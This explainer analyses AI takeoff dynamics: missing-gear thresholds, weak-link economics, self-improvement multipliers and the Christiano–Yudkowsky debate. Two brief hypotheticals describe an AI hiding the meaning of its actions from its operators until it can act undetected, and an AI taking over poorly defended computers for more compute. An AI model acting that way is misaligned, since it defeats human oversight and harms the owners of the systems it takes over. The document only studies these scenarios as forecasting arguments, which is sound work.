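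An eightfold gain is still not a jump if it comes slowly. Each point of quality in the first component adds one point of output, so if that component improves by a point a month, output rises steadily for nearly six years. Output jumps only if this component lags for a long time and then improves quickly. Suppose it has gained one point a year, and a new technique then takes it from 10 to 80 within a year. Output gains as much in that year as it would have in seventy years at the old rate. The technique may be no cleverer than dozens of earlier ones that improved the other three components but hardly raised output.

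### O-rings and weak links

Economists studied this kind of dependence long before they applied it to AI. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, starts from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low temperature. In Kremer's model, making a product takes *n* tasks. A worker's quality *q* is the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task, on average. Leaving capital aside, expected output is proportional to

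*n* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

With twenty tasks, a firm whose workers all have a quality of 0.95 keeps 36% of the maximum value, and one whose workers have 0.99 keeps 82%. Small differences in skill become large differences in output, and Kremer uses this to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. A firm also can't make up for lower quality by hiring more workers, such as two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

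A good worker adds more output when the other workers are good too, so firms that have excellent people in the first *n* − 1 tasks will pay the most for an excellent person in the last. Similarly, the last component of an AI system is worth most to a project that already has all the others. But Kremer's rule is multiplicative, so raising one worker's quality from 0.5 to 1 doubles output however good the others are, as under the halving rule. O-ring theory alone therefore gives no reason to expect a break in the trend.

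In Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest. Automating one task therefore changes how much a firm gains from automating another, and a firm may do best to automate several at once or none. As a result, firms may adopt AI in sudden steps even if its quality improves smoothly. These steps occur in the use of AI, not in its ability, so they resemble payoff thresholds more than missing gears. They may also be hard to see in economy-wide data. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) starts from firms that differ in how effectively they can use AI and derives a smooth constant-elasticity formula for the whole economy. The organization of work inside those firms appears only in the formula's parameters.

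Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume much stronger complementarity than Kremer, with an elasticity of 0.3. They call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at everything software now does, which is about 2% of the US economy, total output would rise by less than 1%. If they did so at all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. Even infinite productivity in 95% of all tasks would raise output only about 3.6 times. Automating the last 5% as well would remove the limit, so automating 95% of tasks is worth very little compared with automating all of them, as Yudkowsky supposes for insights.

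Jones and Tonetti draw nearly the opposite lesson from this, because in their model the weak links disappear slowly. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth accelerates steadily, but incomes explode only around 2060, when automation reaches the last weak links. If machines instead improve at the pace of ordinary business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Growth accelerates gradually over a long period when weak links disappear one after another, and jumps suddenly only if the last few disappear at about the same time.

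The evidence for weak links in the economy is fairly good, though not precise. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would not have helped much, because the remaining tasks would have held output back. The figure depends on the assumed elasticity (at 0.1 it falls to 57%) and on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated and when. It also concerns economies, and the parts of a mind may combine differently.

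AI may be able to cause harm before the last link in a chain of tasks is automated. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to total output, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system.

### Overhang and uneven skills

In the four-component example, the unused quality of the three good components is an overhang, and the bigger it is, the more the system gains when the weak component catches up.

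In 2008 Yudkowsky thought the main overhang was in hardware. He thought computers had become so fast relative to what researchers knew about AI that a program able to use them properly might cause a sudden jump in progress. Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses "recalcitrance" to mean how hard it is to make a system more intelligent. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on one of the book's chapters, the recalcitrance of AI algorithms could be very low if researchers find a single last key insight when much else is ready.

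A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 6* was not persuaded, because each overhang can give only one boost and the reader thought AI had probably already used up those in hardware and content. The reader also saw little help in supposing that the right algorithm does not work at all until it is complete, since that all-or-nothing behavior would itself need explaining. This objection is fair, because an overhang makes a jump bigger once something releases it but doesn't explain why the release should be sudden.

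Since then, the skills AI models already have become a more important kind of overhang than hardware or data. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They warn that a system that scored 90% but could not store such memories would have a kind of amnesia.

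Their total score adds up the abilities, while their engine analogy comes closer to the weakest-part rule, and neither describes these models very well. Under a strict weakest-part rule, the missing memory would make both GPT-4 and GPT-5 worth zero, although GPT-5 was plainly more useful. It was more useful partly because people had found a substitute for memory, which was to put whole collections of code or documents into the model's large working memory each time they used it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and consider this one expensive and unworkable for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. But a workaround that lifts the weakest component even a little above zero makes the eventual jump smaller.

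In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to fix the problems with vision, hearing, speed and false statements. But they thought long-term memory would take a breakthrough about as big as the one behind the first "reasoning" models of 2024, though smaller than the transformer. If they are right, the last part is harder to build than a trivial gear, but it isn't the core of intelligence.

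Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think memory may be the missing piece, but they are much less sure. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book, suggests that a fix for memory and continual learning might make everything "click". It also suggests that the human advance may have required many factors, each of which had to be good enough before the whole worked. For AI, any of a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece, and nobody knows how close any of them is.

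AI Impacts discusses a related argument, "uneven skills". To replace a person at a task, a machine needs at least minimal ability in every skill the task involves. By the time it reaches that level in its worst skill, it may be far better than people at its best ones. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles. Cyclists' safety would then jump when such cars became common. Likewise, the first AI that could do all of a scientist's job would already know more than any person, hold more in working memory and read far faster, and its owners could run many copies of it.

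AI Impacts answers that the same thing should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another. Replacements are common and large jumps are rare, so uneven skills can't often cause large jumps. People can also supply the skills a machine lacks. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of the four components in the example, and an AI scores 10, 80, 85 and 90. With an elasticity of 0.3, the AI alone produces 18 and the person alone produces 50. If the person takes over the AI's weak component, together they produce 69. When engineers later raise that component to 80, the AI's own output jumps from 18 to 83, but the best available output rises only from 69 to 83.

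Human help can't always make up for a skill an AI lacks, as AI Impacts acknowledges. If a computer thinks fast but steers badly, a human who does the driving can't use its speed. Similarly, a person who supplies an AI's missing skill limits the whole process to human speed, so an AI that no longer needed the person could work much faster. The uneven-skills argument is therefore strongest for abilities that are useful only when the machine does the entire task.

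### Who crosses first

Finding a missing gear can turn a short lead into a very large one for a while. Suppose two projects find the same twenty parts in the same order, and one is a month ahead. If each part adds equal value, the leader reaches 100% when the follower is at 95%. Under the halving rule, the follower is at 50%. If the system needs every part, the follower is at 0%. The leader is only one part ahead in each case, and luck could easily account for that. In a remark that Rice collects, the computer engineer Wei Dai speculates that the decisive step may take only a few design tweaks, and that luck or slightly greater talent could be enough for a fairly small project to get there first.

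That project would still need the other 19 parts. If those parts are in published papers and freely available models, many groups might stumble on the last one, but if a few companies keep them secret, only those companies can. The follower in the example also gets its own twentieth part a month later and draws level. It may catch up even sooner, because it has only one small part to copy.

The missing gear therefore helps determine who crosses the threshold first, but not how long they stay ahead. To extend its lead, the leader would have to keep the part secret, use the month to obstruct its rivals, or have an AI that could improve itself further in that time. Commercial advantage might also last longer than the technical lead. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes an economy where producers depend on every link in a chain but consumers can easily switch between finished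 products, so total output depends disproportionately on the most productive suppliers. If AI customers switch as easily, most may move to the leader within the month, though they can also leave once the follower catches up.

All this assumes that the parts of intelligence combine in the required way, which nobody has shown. Dai's evidence is the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain must have had nearly the same architecture as a typical professor's. Dai thinks it could not have contained separate improvements to many modules, so a few changes must have made a great difference. But von Neumann may have had thousands of slight advantages that added up. A typical professor's brain also already works, so the comparison has little bearing on whether a system missing one part would be useless.

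Looking for gears by removing parts from a working system exaggerates the parts' importance, because the rest of the system was designed around them. A clock stops when someone takes out a wheel, but a clockmaker who had never had such a wheel would have built a different clock. Similarly, users of GPT-5 used its working memory in place of the long-term memory it lacked. A fairer test would compare the best system anyone could build before a part was available with the best one soon afterward, and then check whether earlier parts had made as much difference when they were new.

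## A second kind of threshold: improvement that sustains itself

A project that is slightly ahead could extend its lead if its AI improved itself before the others caught up. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so a better system can speed up the search for the next one. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers. If *k* is 1 or more, progress sustains itself. A run of ordinary improvements might raise *k* to 1 without anyone having a large insight or finding a missing gear.

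### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky borrowed *k* from nuclear physics, and his example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is the first nuclear reactor. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team stacked alternate layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may escape the pile or split other atoms. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another. Each new layer raised *k* a little, and Fermi calculated that it would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

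On December 2, with layer 57 finished, the team began to pull out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. After each pull the radiation rose and then leveled off. At the first pull Fermi correctly predicted where the pen would stop on the chart. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the trace would keep climbing. The pile then ran for 28 minutes at a *k* of 1.0006, with its neutron intensity doubling every two minutes.

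Layer 57 contained the same materials as the layers below it, and adding it took no new idea. It was not a missing gear either, because a pile of 56 layers already multiplied neutrons a great deal. We can work out how much a process multiplies below the threshold. One improvement triggers *k* more on average, those trigger *k*² more, and so on. The total, including the first, is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

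| *k* | Total improvements | Rounds until half have arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |

Equal steps in *k* can therefore have very unequal effects. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 raises the total from 10 to 11, but going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it from 50 to 100. This supports Rice's objection to Hanson, since each step might come from an improvement of the same size. But the bigger totals take longer to arrive. If each round is a new generation of AI models and takes six months, the first 50 of the 100 improvements at *k* = 0.99 would take more than thirty years.

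Progress changes smoothly as *k* passes 1, with the growth rate passing gradually through zero. After ten rounds, counting the original improvement as the first, the total is 9.6 times the original improvement if *k* is 0.99, 10 times if it is 1, and 10.5 times if it is 1.01. Only the eventual outcome changes abruptly, because the process dies out if *k* is below 1 and otherwise continues without end.

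Fermi's pile showed the difference within minutes because its rounds were so short. At a *k* of 1.0006, intensity takes about 1,155 rounds to double, so a doubling time of two minutes means a round lasted about a tenth of a second. A pile at 0.9994 with rounds of the same length and no outside supply of neutrons would lose half its intensity every two minutes. After an hour, the pile at 1.0006 would be about a billion times as intense as at the start, and the pile at 0.9994 about a billionth. The rounds of AI research are far longer, so an equally small excess over 1 would go unnoticed for years. A sudden break would require *k* to rise well above 1 quickly, or the rounds to become very short.

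Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. Fermi could predict the critical layer because he had a model of how neutrons multiply. One commenter on the post thought this put Hanson, rather than Yudkowsky, in Fermi's position, since Hanson had an established theory and a definite forecast. Another replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism he could test in advance, while Hanson had fitted a rough trend to several historical events. The second commenter added that Yudkowsky had no numerical model either.

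### Cascades and cycles

Yudkowsky calls the pile a cycle, because its output becomes its input and the same step repeats. In a cascade, each step leads to a different one. He suggests, for example, that farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. A cascade can turn steady effort into a burst of progress if each step happens to put another easy step within reach, and the burst ends when a step leads to nothing new.

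Programmers can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so every round of improvement needs a new idea, and a value of *k* measured on this year's improvements may not hold for next year's. Yudkowsky accepts that self-improving AI would therefore grow less regularly than the chain reaction in a uranium pile. But he thinks its average *k* would still be meaningful if improvements kept triggering others very regularly.

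The factor also depends on resources. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a "resource bonanza", in which a slowly improving AI suddenly gets far more computing power, perhaps by renting it or by taking over poorly defended computers. The same AI can then do more research, and every later improvement to its code takes effect on all the new hardware. If 10,000 times the computing power made its research only ten times as fast, changes that would have taken fifty years would take five. This is probably the easiest way to imagine *k* going well past 1 in a single step without a new idea. But it requires a large reserve of hardware, which a company doesn't have if it already runs its best models on every chip it can get.

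### Returns to research

More recent work mostly uses a different number, *r*. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains *r* as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. For AI software, the input is all the research effort so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 would. Software has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much AI work, or when its quality improves enough to help research by the same amount.

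Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Once cumulative input has doubled, adding another 1% to it takes twice as much work as before. If software has doubled exactly once in the meantime, AI can supply twice as much work, and growth continues at the same rate. If software has more than doubled, growth speeds up, and if it has less than doubled, growth slows down. In symbols, let *I* be cumulative input and let software be proportional to *I*^*r*. Then

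*dI*/*dt* = *c* × *I*^*r*,

where *c* is a constant, and each doubling of software takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.9 | 2 years | 14.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 7 months | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

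Software with *r* below the threshold of 1 keeps improving, but more and more slowly, whereas a chain reaction in the pile dies out when *k* is below 1. Crossing *r* = 1 also causes no sudden jump in speed. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 1.1 about halves the time needed for ten doublings, and raising it from 1.1 to 2 more than halves that time again.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a number closer to *k*. It is the boost that a gain in capability gives to later research, divided by the extra difficulty of making the next gain. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the effect fades. Overall progress can be fast in either case. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or researchers speed up progress without moving the system across the threshold, and a system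 that has just crossed it is hard to tell from one that is merely accelerating. The number can also fall back below 1 as research gets harder, ending the self-amplifying period.

The length of a cycle limits growth even above the threshold. If Burtsev's number is 1.5 and each new system takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement takes at least ten months to double, however much effort goes into research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly concludes that growth can be hyperbolic, with capability going to infinity by a fixed date, only if the length of a cycle shrinks rapidly toward zero. For example, if each new system takes at least a week, growth may still outpace every exponential, but it never becomes infinitely steep.

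### How close is AI to the threshold?

Davidson and colleagues collect estimates of *r* for several kinds of software: about 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under given limits), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for problem solvers. These figures measure how much less computing power the same task needs after more research. They leave out new abilities, which would raise *r*, and shortages of computing power for experiments, which would lower it. After allowing for those shortages, Davidson and colleagues consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range.

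They estimate about a 50% chance that software research alone could keep accelerating, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots build the chips as well. The last loop depends on factories, so it would presumably run much more slowly than the software loop.

Better data could raise or lower the software estimate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports ranges for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models that together include values above and below 1. It also describes the available measures of research effort and its results as very imperfect.

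In the newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli objects to treating all research labor as interchangeable, since that would imply that enough first-year computer-science students could outdo one of the best AI researchers. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI does with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. Sustained acceleration needs both to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave progress limited by the tasks people still have to do, while capability gains alone spread the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks.

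Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency, which correspond to *r*, at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the break-even point of 2. The estimate for the returns on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs over their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving, since published estimates differ by a factor of about ten.

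Fermi knew to within one layer when his pile would become critical, because he had measurements to go with his model. AI forecasters have a model but no comparable measurements, and the evidence is consistent with values from less than half the threshold to more than twice it.

### The last tasks to automate

These calculations of *r* start from a point at which AI does all the research. Before that it will do only part of it, and the last few tasks may then matter a great deal. Suppose AI does a share *f* of research tasks 1,000 times faster and people do the rest at their old speed. Research as a whole then runs

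1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/1000)

times as fast as before. Automating 90% of tasks makes it about 10 times as fast, 99% about 91 times, and 100% a thousand times. The last 1% therefore brings an elevenfold gain, even if it is no harder to automate than any other 1%.

One reply is that people move to the remaining tasks. In a project done in consecutive stages, each stage might have its own specialists, in proportion to its length. If AI takes over 90% of the work, everyone can help with the other 10%. That part then has ten times as many people and takes, at best, a tenth of the time it used to. In general, if AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work, moving people reduces the time needed for the human part from 1 − *f* of the project's original length to, at best, (1 − *f*)².

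| Share automated | People keep to their own tasks | People move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| 90% | 10 | 92 |
| 99% | 91 | 917 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, nearly all the speed-up comes before the last 1% of tasks, which adds only 9%. That column shows the best case, because ten times as many people rarely finish a job ten times as fast, and a chip designer can't always help a mathematician. If the same few people already did every stage, the left-hand column counts the time that automation saves them, so they gain nothing more by moving to other stages.

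Tadepalli's model also lets people move between tasks, and extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another. If AI supplies a thousand times as much research labor as people do, his formula gives a speed-up of about 200 at 90% automation and 960 at 99%. On those assumptions, most of the speed-up again comes before full automation.

Tadepalli's model doesn't need full automation for an explosion either. People always keep some tasks in the model, and an explosion depends on how quickly their share shrinks. He estimates this from the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as he assumes, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The human share then shrinks steadily, and no single task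 is the missing gear.

### Does anything special happen at *k* = 1?

In 2022 Christiano told Soares that he did not consider *k* = 1 the key threshold. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to believe that early AI systems would improve some parts of their own design but soon run into diminishing returns. On that view, a further advance, quite possibly a single innovation, would then raise *k* above 1, and AI would improve rapidly while people were still doing most of the world's research.

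Christiano expected *k* to pass 1 well before takeoff, while progress was still slow by human standards, though accelerating. AI would automate some parts of research while people kept adding value in others, and the pace would pick up over years. The improvements would look like ordinary research, and companies could share them as they do now. He also expected AI to surpass people at many other tasks before it did so at AI research. He predicted that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year elsewhere.

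The automation table supports him on the main point, since research is already twice as fast when AI does half the tasks. But partial automation may not feel gradual. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort is growing about 4%. Suppose AI's contribution starts at 1% of the human one, and total effort is the sum of the two. The total grows by 28% in the first year and nearly sixfold in the second. Someone who watched only the total would see a sharp break, even though both growth rates are constant and the calculation includes no feedback from AI to AI research.

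Soares replied that his view did not rest on self-improvement. He thought that he and Yudkowsky might earlier have confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. He still expected AI to cross some threshold of that kind, and thought self-improvement would add to the effect. Soares thus conceded much of Christiano's point about *k*, but whether AI has other thresholds ahead remains an open question.

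Even if Christiano is right, one project could still pull far ahead. Ord notes that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If two projects follow the hyperbola *A* = 10/(10 − *t*), with one three months behind the other, the leader is 5% ahead at year five. Three months before year ten, it has twice the rival's ability, although neither project has made a jump and the rival is still three months behind.

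Whether this happens depends on how much the projects learn from each other. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each would be below it alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories triggers 0.6 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.5 at the other. The factor for the pair is then 1.1. If one laboratory keeps its work secret, improvements can no longer go back and forth, and the factor drops to 0.6 even if that laboratory still learns from its rival. Secrecy would then end the self-sustaining growth that the leader hoped to keep for itself. It would help the leader only if the leader's own factor were already above 1, or if it needed just a short head start.

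### Losses in the loop

AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

Lambert's first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but raising that score doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill. Software for designing AI models automatically caused great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

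He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for them every day. Copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas, and people have to supervise them. Finally, he expects company leaders to keep deciding who gets expensive computing power, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

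Friction of this kind slows a self-sustaining process but stops it only if the losses are large enough. Burtsev's model includes the fraction of each gain that survives the development process and reaches the next system. If the reproduction number would be 1.5 without losses, the process could lose up to a third of every gain before it fell below the threshold. Past estimates of *r* already reflect some friction, because human researchers also duplicate one another's work and compete for resources. But people are less alike than copies of one model, so Lambert's point about similar ideas could still mean a lower *r* for AI researchers than for human ones.

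Lambert's argument about narrowness is harder to assess. Tadepalli finds efficiency a more likely bottleneck than the range of tasks AI can do, but he measures a task's difficulty by its length, which may miss the kind of judgment Lambert has in mind. Lambert expects AI to move from writing low-level code to making decisions about model design. OpenAI's pretraining loss (its models' error in predicting unseen text) fell much faster in 2026, which is not what a continued linear trend would look like. But this does not refute Lambert, who also predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step.

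To settle the matter, researchers would have to trace improvements through several generations of models and measure how much each generation speeds up work on the next. Burtsev notes that current tests measure how well AI agents do research tasks, but not yet how much a gain in that ability speeds up later AI development.

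## The third view: thresholds are smoothed out before they matter

Someone can expect a smooth takeoff and still accept that thresholds exist. The parts of intelligence may depend heavily on one another, and AI may become far more useful at a certain level of ability, but people might still reach that level through small steps that everyone can see. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is the best-known case for this view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says the essay revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones.

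Christiano says the main disagreement is about the period before superintelligence. He describes the abrupt view as one in which weaker AI systems hardly matter and economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expects very powerful AI to come first, so incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world that AI had already made strange. Yudkowsky says the jump to 3,000% isn't his view. He mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone.

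### A slightly worse version usually comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will come first and will already transform the world almost as much. His argument rests on the idea that a worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself. He also argues that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier for an AI that could merely transform the world. That earlier AI would have brought six months of enormous profits.

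In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued more specifically that if one AI can improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done it in a month, and the earlier one would have taken off instead.

AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to the argument that AGI could cause sudden change because a developer who has one can run a huge number of copies. All software is easy to copy. A better audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each of them it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts concludes that copying may amplify a jump that has some other cause, but that it's hard to see how copying could start one.

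A reader's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* extends the argument beyond today's language models to the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

Yudkowsky denies that similar designs must have similar effects. In his example, a design with 19 of 20 insights can have a very different effect from one with all 20. With some technologies, nobody can build a slightly worse version. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that even the worst nuclear weapon anyone could have invented would have been far more explosive than any chemical one. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* attributes the jump to the very different scales on which chemical and nuclear reactions release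 energy, with no alternative in between. AI Impacts sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

Christiano allows for another exception, which he thinks is rare. If a project has an enormous fixed cost that its builders can't reduce by accepting a worse product, the first version may be much better than anything that came before.

A precursor may also exist and work without having any visible effect. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. Nobody sells such an AI, and it has good reason to do nothing, because its operators would catch it. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so a small gain in its ability to hide is enough to take it from no action to full action. Laws can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky argues that using AI to design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is worth little if approval takes years. If most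 of the economy is like this, AI might improve for a long time without much effect on output, until it could get around regulators.

His last objection is that Christiano's premise doesn't specify how long before the better version the worse one comes. An almost critical pile existed only about an hour before Fermi's critical one. If ability rises by ten points a year, a system two points behind the best is about ten weeks older. If ability rises by ten points a month, it is six days older, and nobody will have had time to earn absurd profits from it.

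### People pay to cross a known threshold early

AI Impacts thinks there is better reason to expect smooth progress in things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures. If people know that an advance will bring an outsized gain, they will keep putting in more effort until that effort offsets much of the gain.

Its example is a gun that is a hundred times more useful if it fires at just over 500 meters per second than at just under. Suppose that extra speed is otherwise only slightly useful, and that current guns fire at 100 meters per second. Manufacturers will be willing to make the faster gun even if it costs them nearly a hundred times as much as a current one. Say an ordinary gun costs $100 and gives its owner $200 worth of use, so a fast one gives $20,000 worth. The fast gun is then a better deal at any price below $10,000. Suppose the first one costs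 $9,500, and the cost then falls by a fifth each year.

| | Speed (meters per second) | Cost | Use per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gun | 100 | $100 | $2.00 |
| First fast gun | 500 | $9,500 | $2.11 |
| Fast gun ten years later | 500 | $1,020 | $19.60 |
| Fast gun twenty years later | 500 | $110 | $183 |

Speed jumps fivefold, but value for money rises by 5% at first and then by 25% a year, so the hundredfold gain takes about two decades. If the manufacturers had waited until a fast gun cost $100, the whole gain would have come at once. AI Impacts calls this a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it. Nuclear weapons seem to fit the argument, since they were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

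Christiano makes a related argument about "universality", a system's ability to go on learning by itself until it reaches any level of capability, given enough time. Designers try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage, so if universality is very valuable, they will give up speed or low cost to get it sooner, and the first universal AI will be a poor one. This is a reason to doubt the picture of early AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks, with a sudden takeoff on the day it disappears. In 2018 Christiano believed that researchers could already build universal AI if they tried, but didn't because it would be really slow and universality didn't yet matter to performance.

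Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the first universal AI will be weak, but he doubts that it will stay weak for years once someone runs it on a hundred times the hardware. AI Impacts replies, in its discussion of brain size, that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. A hundredfold reserve of unused hardware would mean that they had overlooked a cheap way to do better, or that the opportunity had only just appeared. A new algorithm could create such an opportunity, but then the algorithm would need explaining.

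A more serious problem with the argument from investment is that it appears to assume people can know in advance where the threshold is, a point Rice raises as a question in *Missing gear for intelligence*. If nobody suspects that anything special happens at 500 meters per second, manufacturers have no reason to spend $9,500 on a gun. They might add ten meters per second a year at the same cost, and after forty years the value of a gun would jump a hundredfold overnight.

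Partial knowledge smooths out only part of the jump. A manufacturer who sees a one-in-ten chance of something special at 500 would risk roughly a tenth as much, or about $1,000 a gun. The attempt would come later, when fast guns had become cheaper to make, and if it succeeded, value for money would jump about tenfold. AI developers probably have partial knowledge too. They know an AI able to do all AI research would be immensely valuable, and they spend accordingly, but they don't know how close it is. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that AI might need an entirely different architecture and a decade of scientific advances.

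Even a known threshold can be hard to reach by spending more. Gun manufacturers can trade money for speed, but if the missing part is an idea, a tenfold budget may only pay for more people to look in the wrong place. Once someone has the idea, using it may cost almost nothing, so there would be little expense to offset the gain.

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed such a case in 2021. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that starts working only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a small change that keeps the signals inside a neural network at a steady scale during training. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but denied that it happens to the best system in the field, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. On this account, a missing gear is usually something one project lacks and another already has,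 so the project that adds it catches up with the leaders but doesn't overtake them.

This depends on how crowded the field is. Yudkowsky thinks that important advances very often come from places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee that two teams were trying the same thing. Many companies were spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with that kind of hardware was building a similar system. Christiano instead says that jumps like AlphaGo happen when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, which can't happen again once large laboratories are spending all they can. His forecast of smooth progress partly assumes that spending will also grow smoothly. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

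### Something else stands in for the missing part

AI Impacts notes that human drivers already use computers to navigate, so cars' ability to find their way will not jump when self-driving cars replace ordinary ones. Machines excel at navigation, and drivers began using them for it before machines could drive. People can likewise supply the skills an AI lacks, as in the example with four components.

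Christiano expects this to continue up to full automation. He thinks that by the time people leave a process completely, they will have been improving its output only modestly, so their leaving will change little. Yudkowsky answers that this is not a very good description of how people were removed from playing Go, or horses from automobiles; nobody built a series of cars that each relied on the horse a little less.

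A machine's speed is still wasted while a person has to take part in every step. If an AI needs one second for each of a project's 1,000 steps and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, the AI's work takes about 17 minutes and the checking takes about 167 hours. How much this matters depends on how the person's part shrinks.

| The person checks | Time for the project |
|---|---|
| Every step | 167 hours |
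| Every tenth step | 17 hours |
| Every hundredth step | 1.9 hours |
| No steps | 17 minutes |

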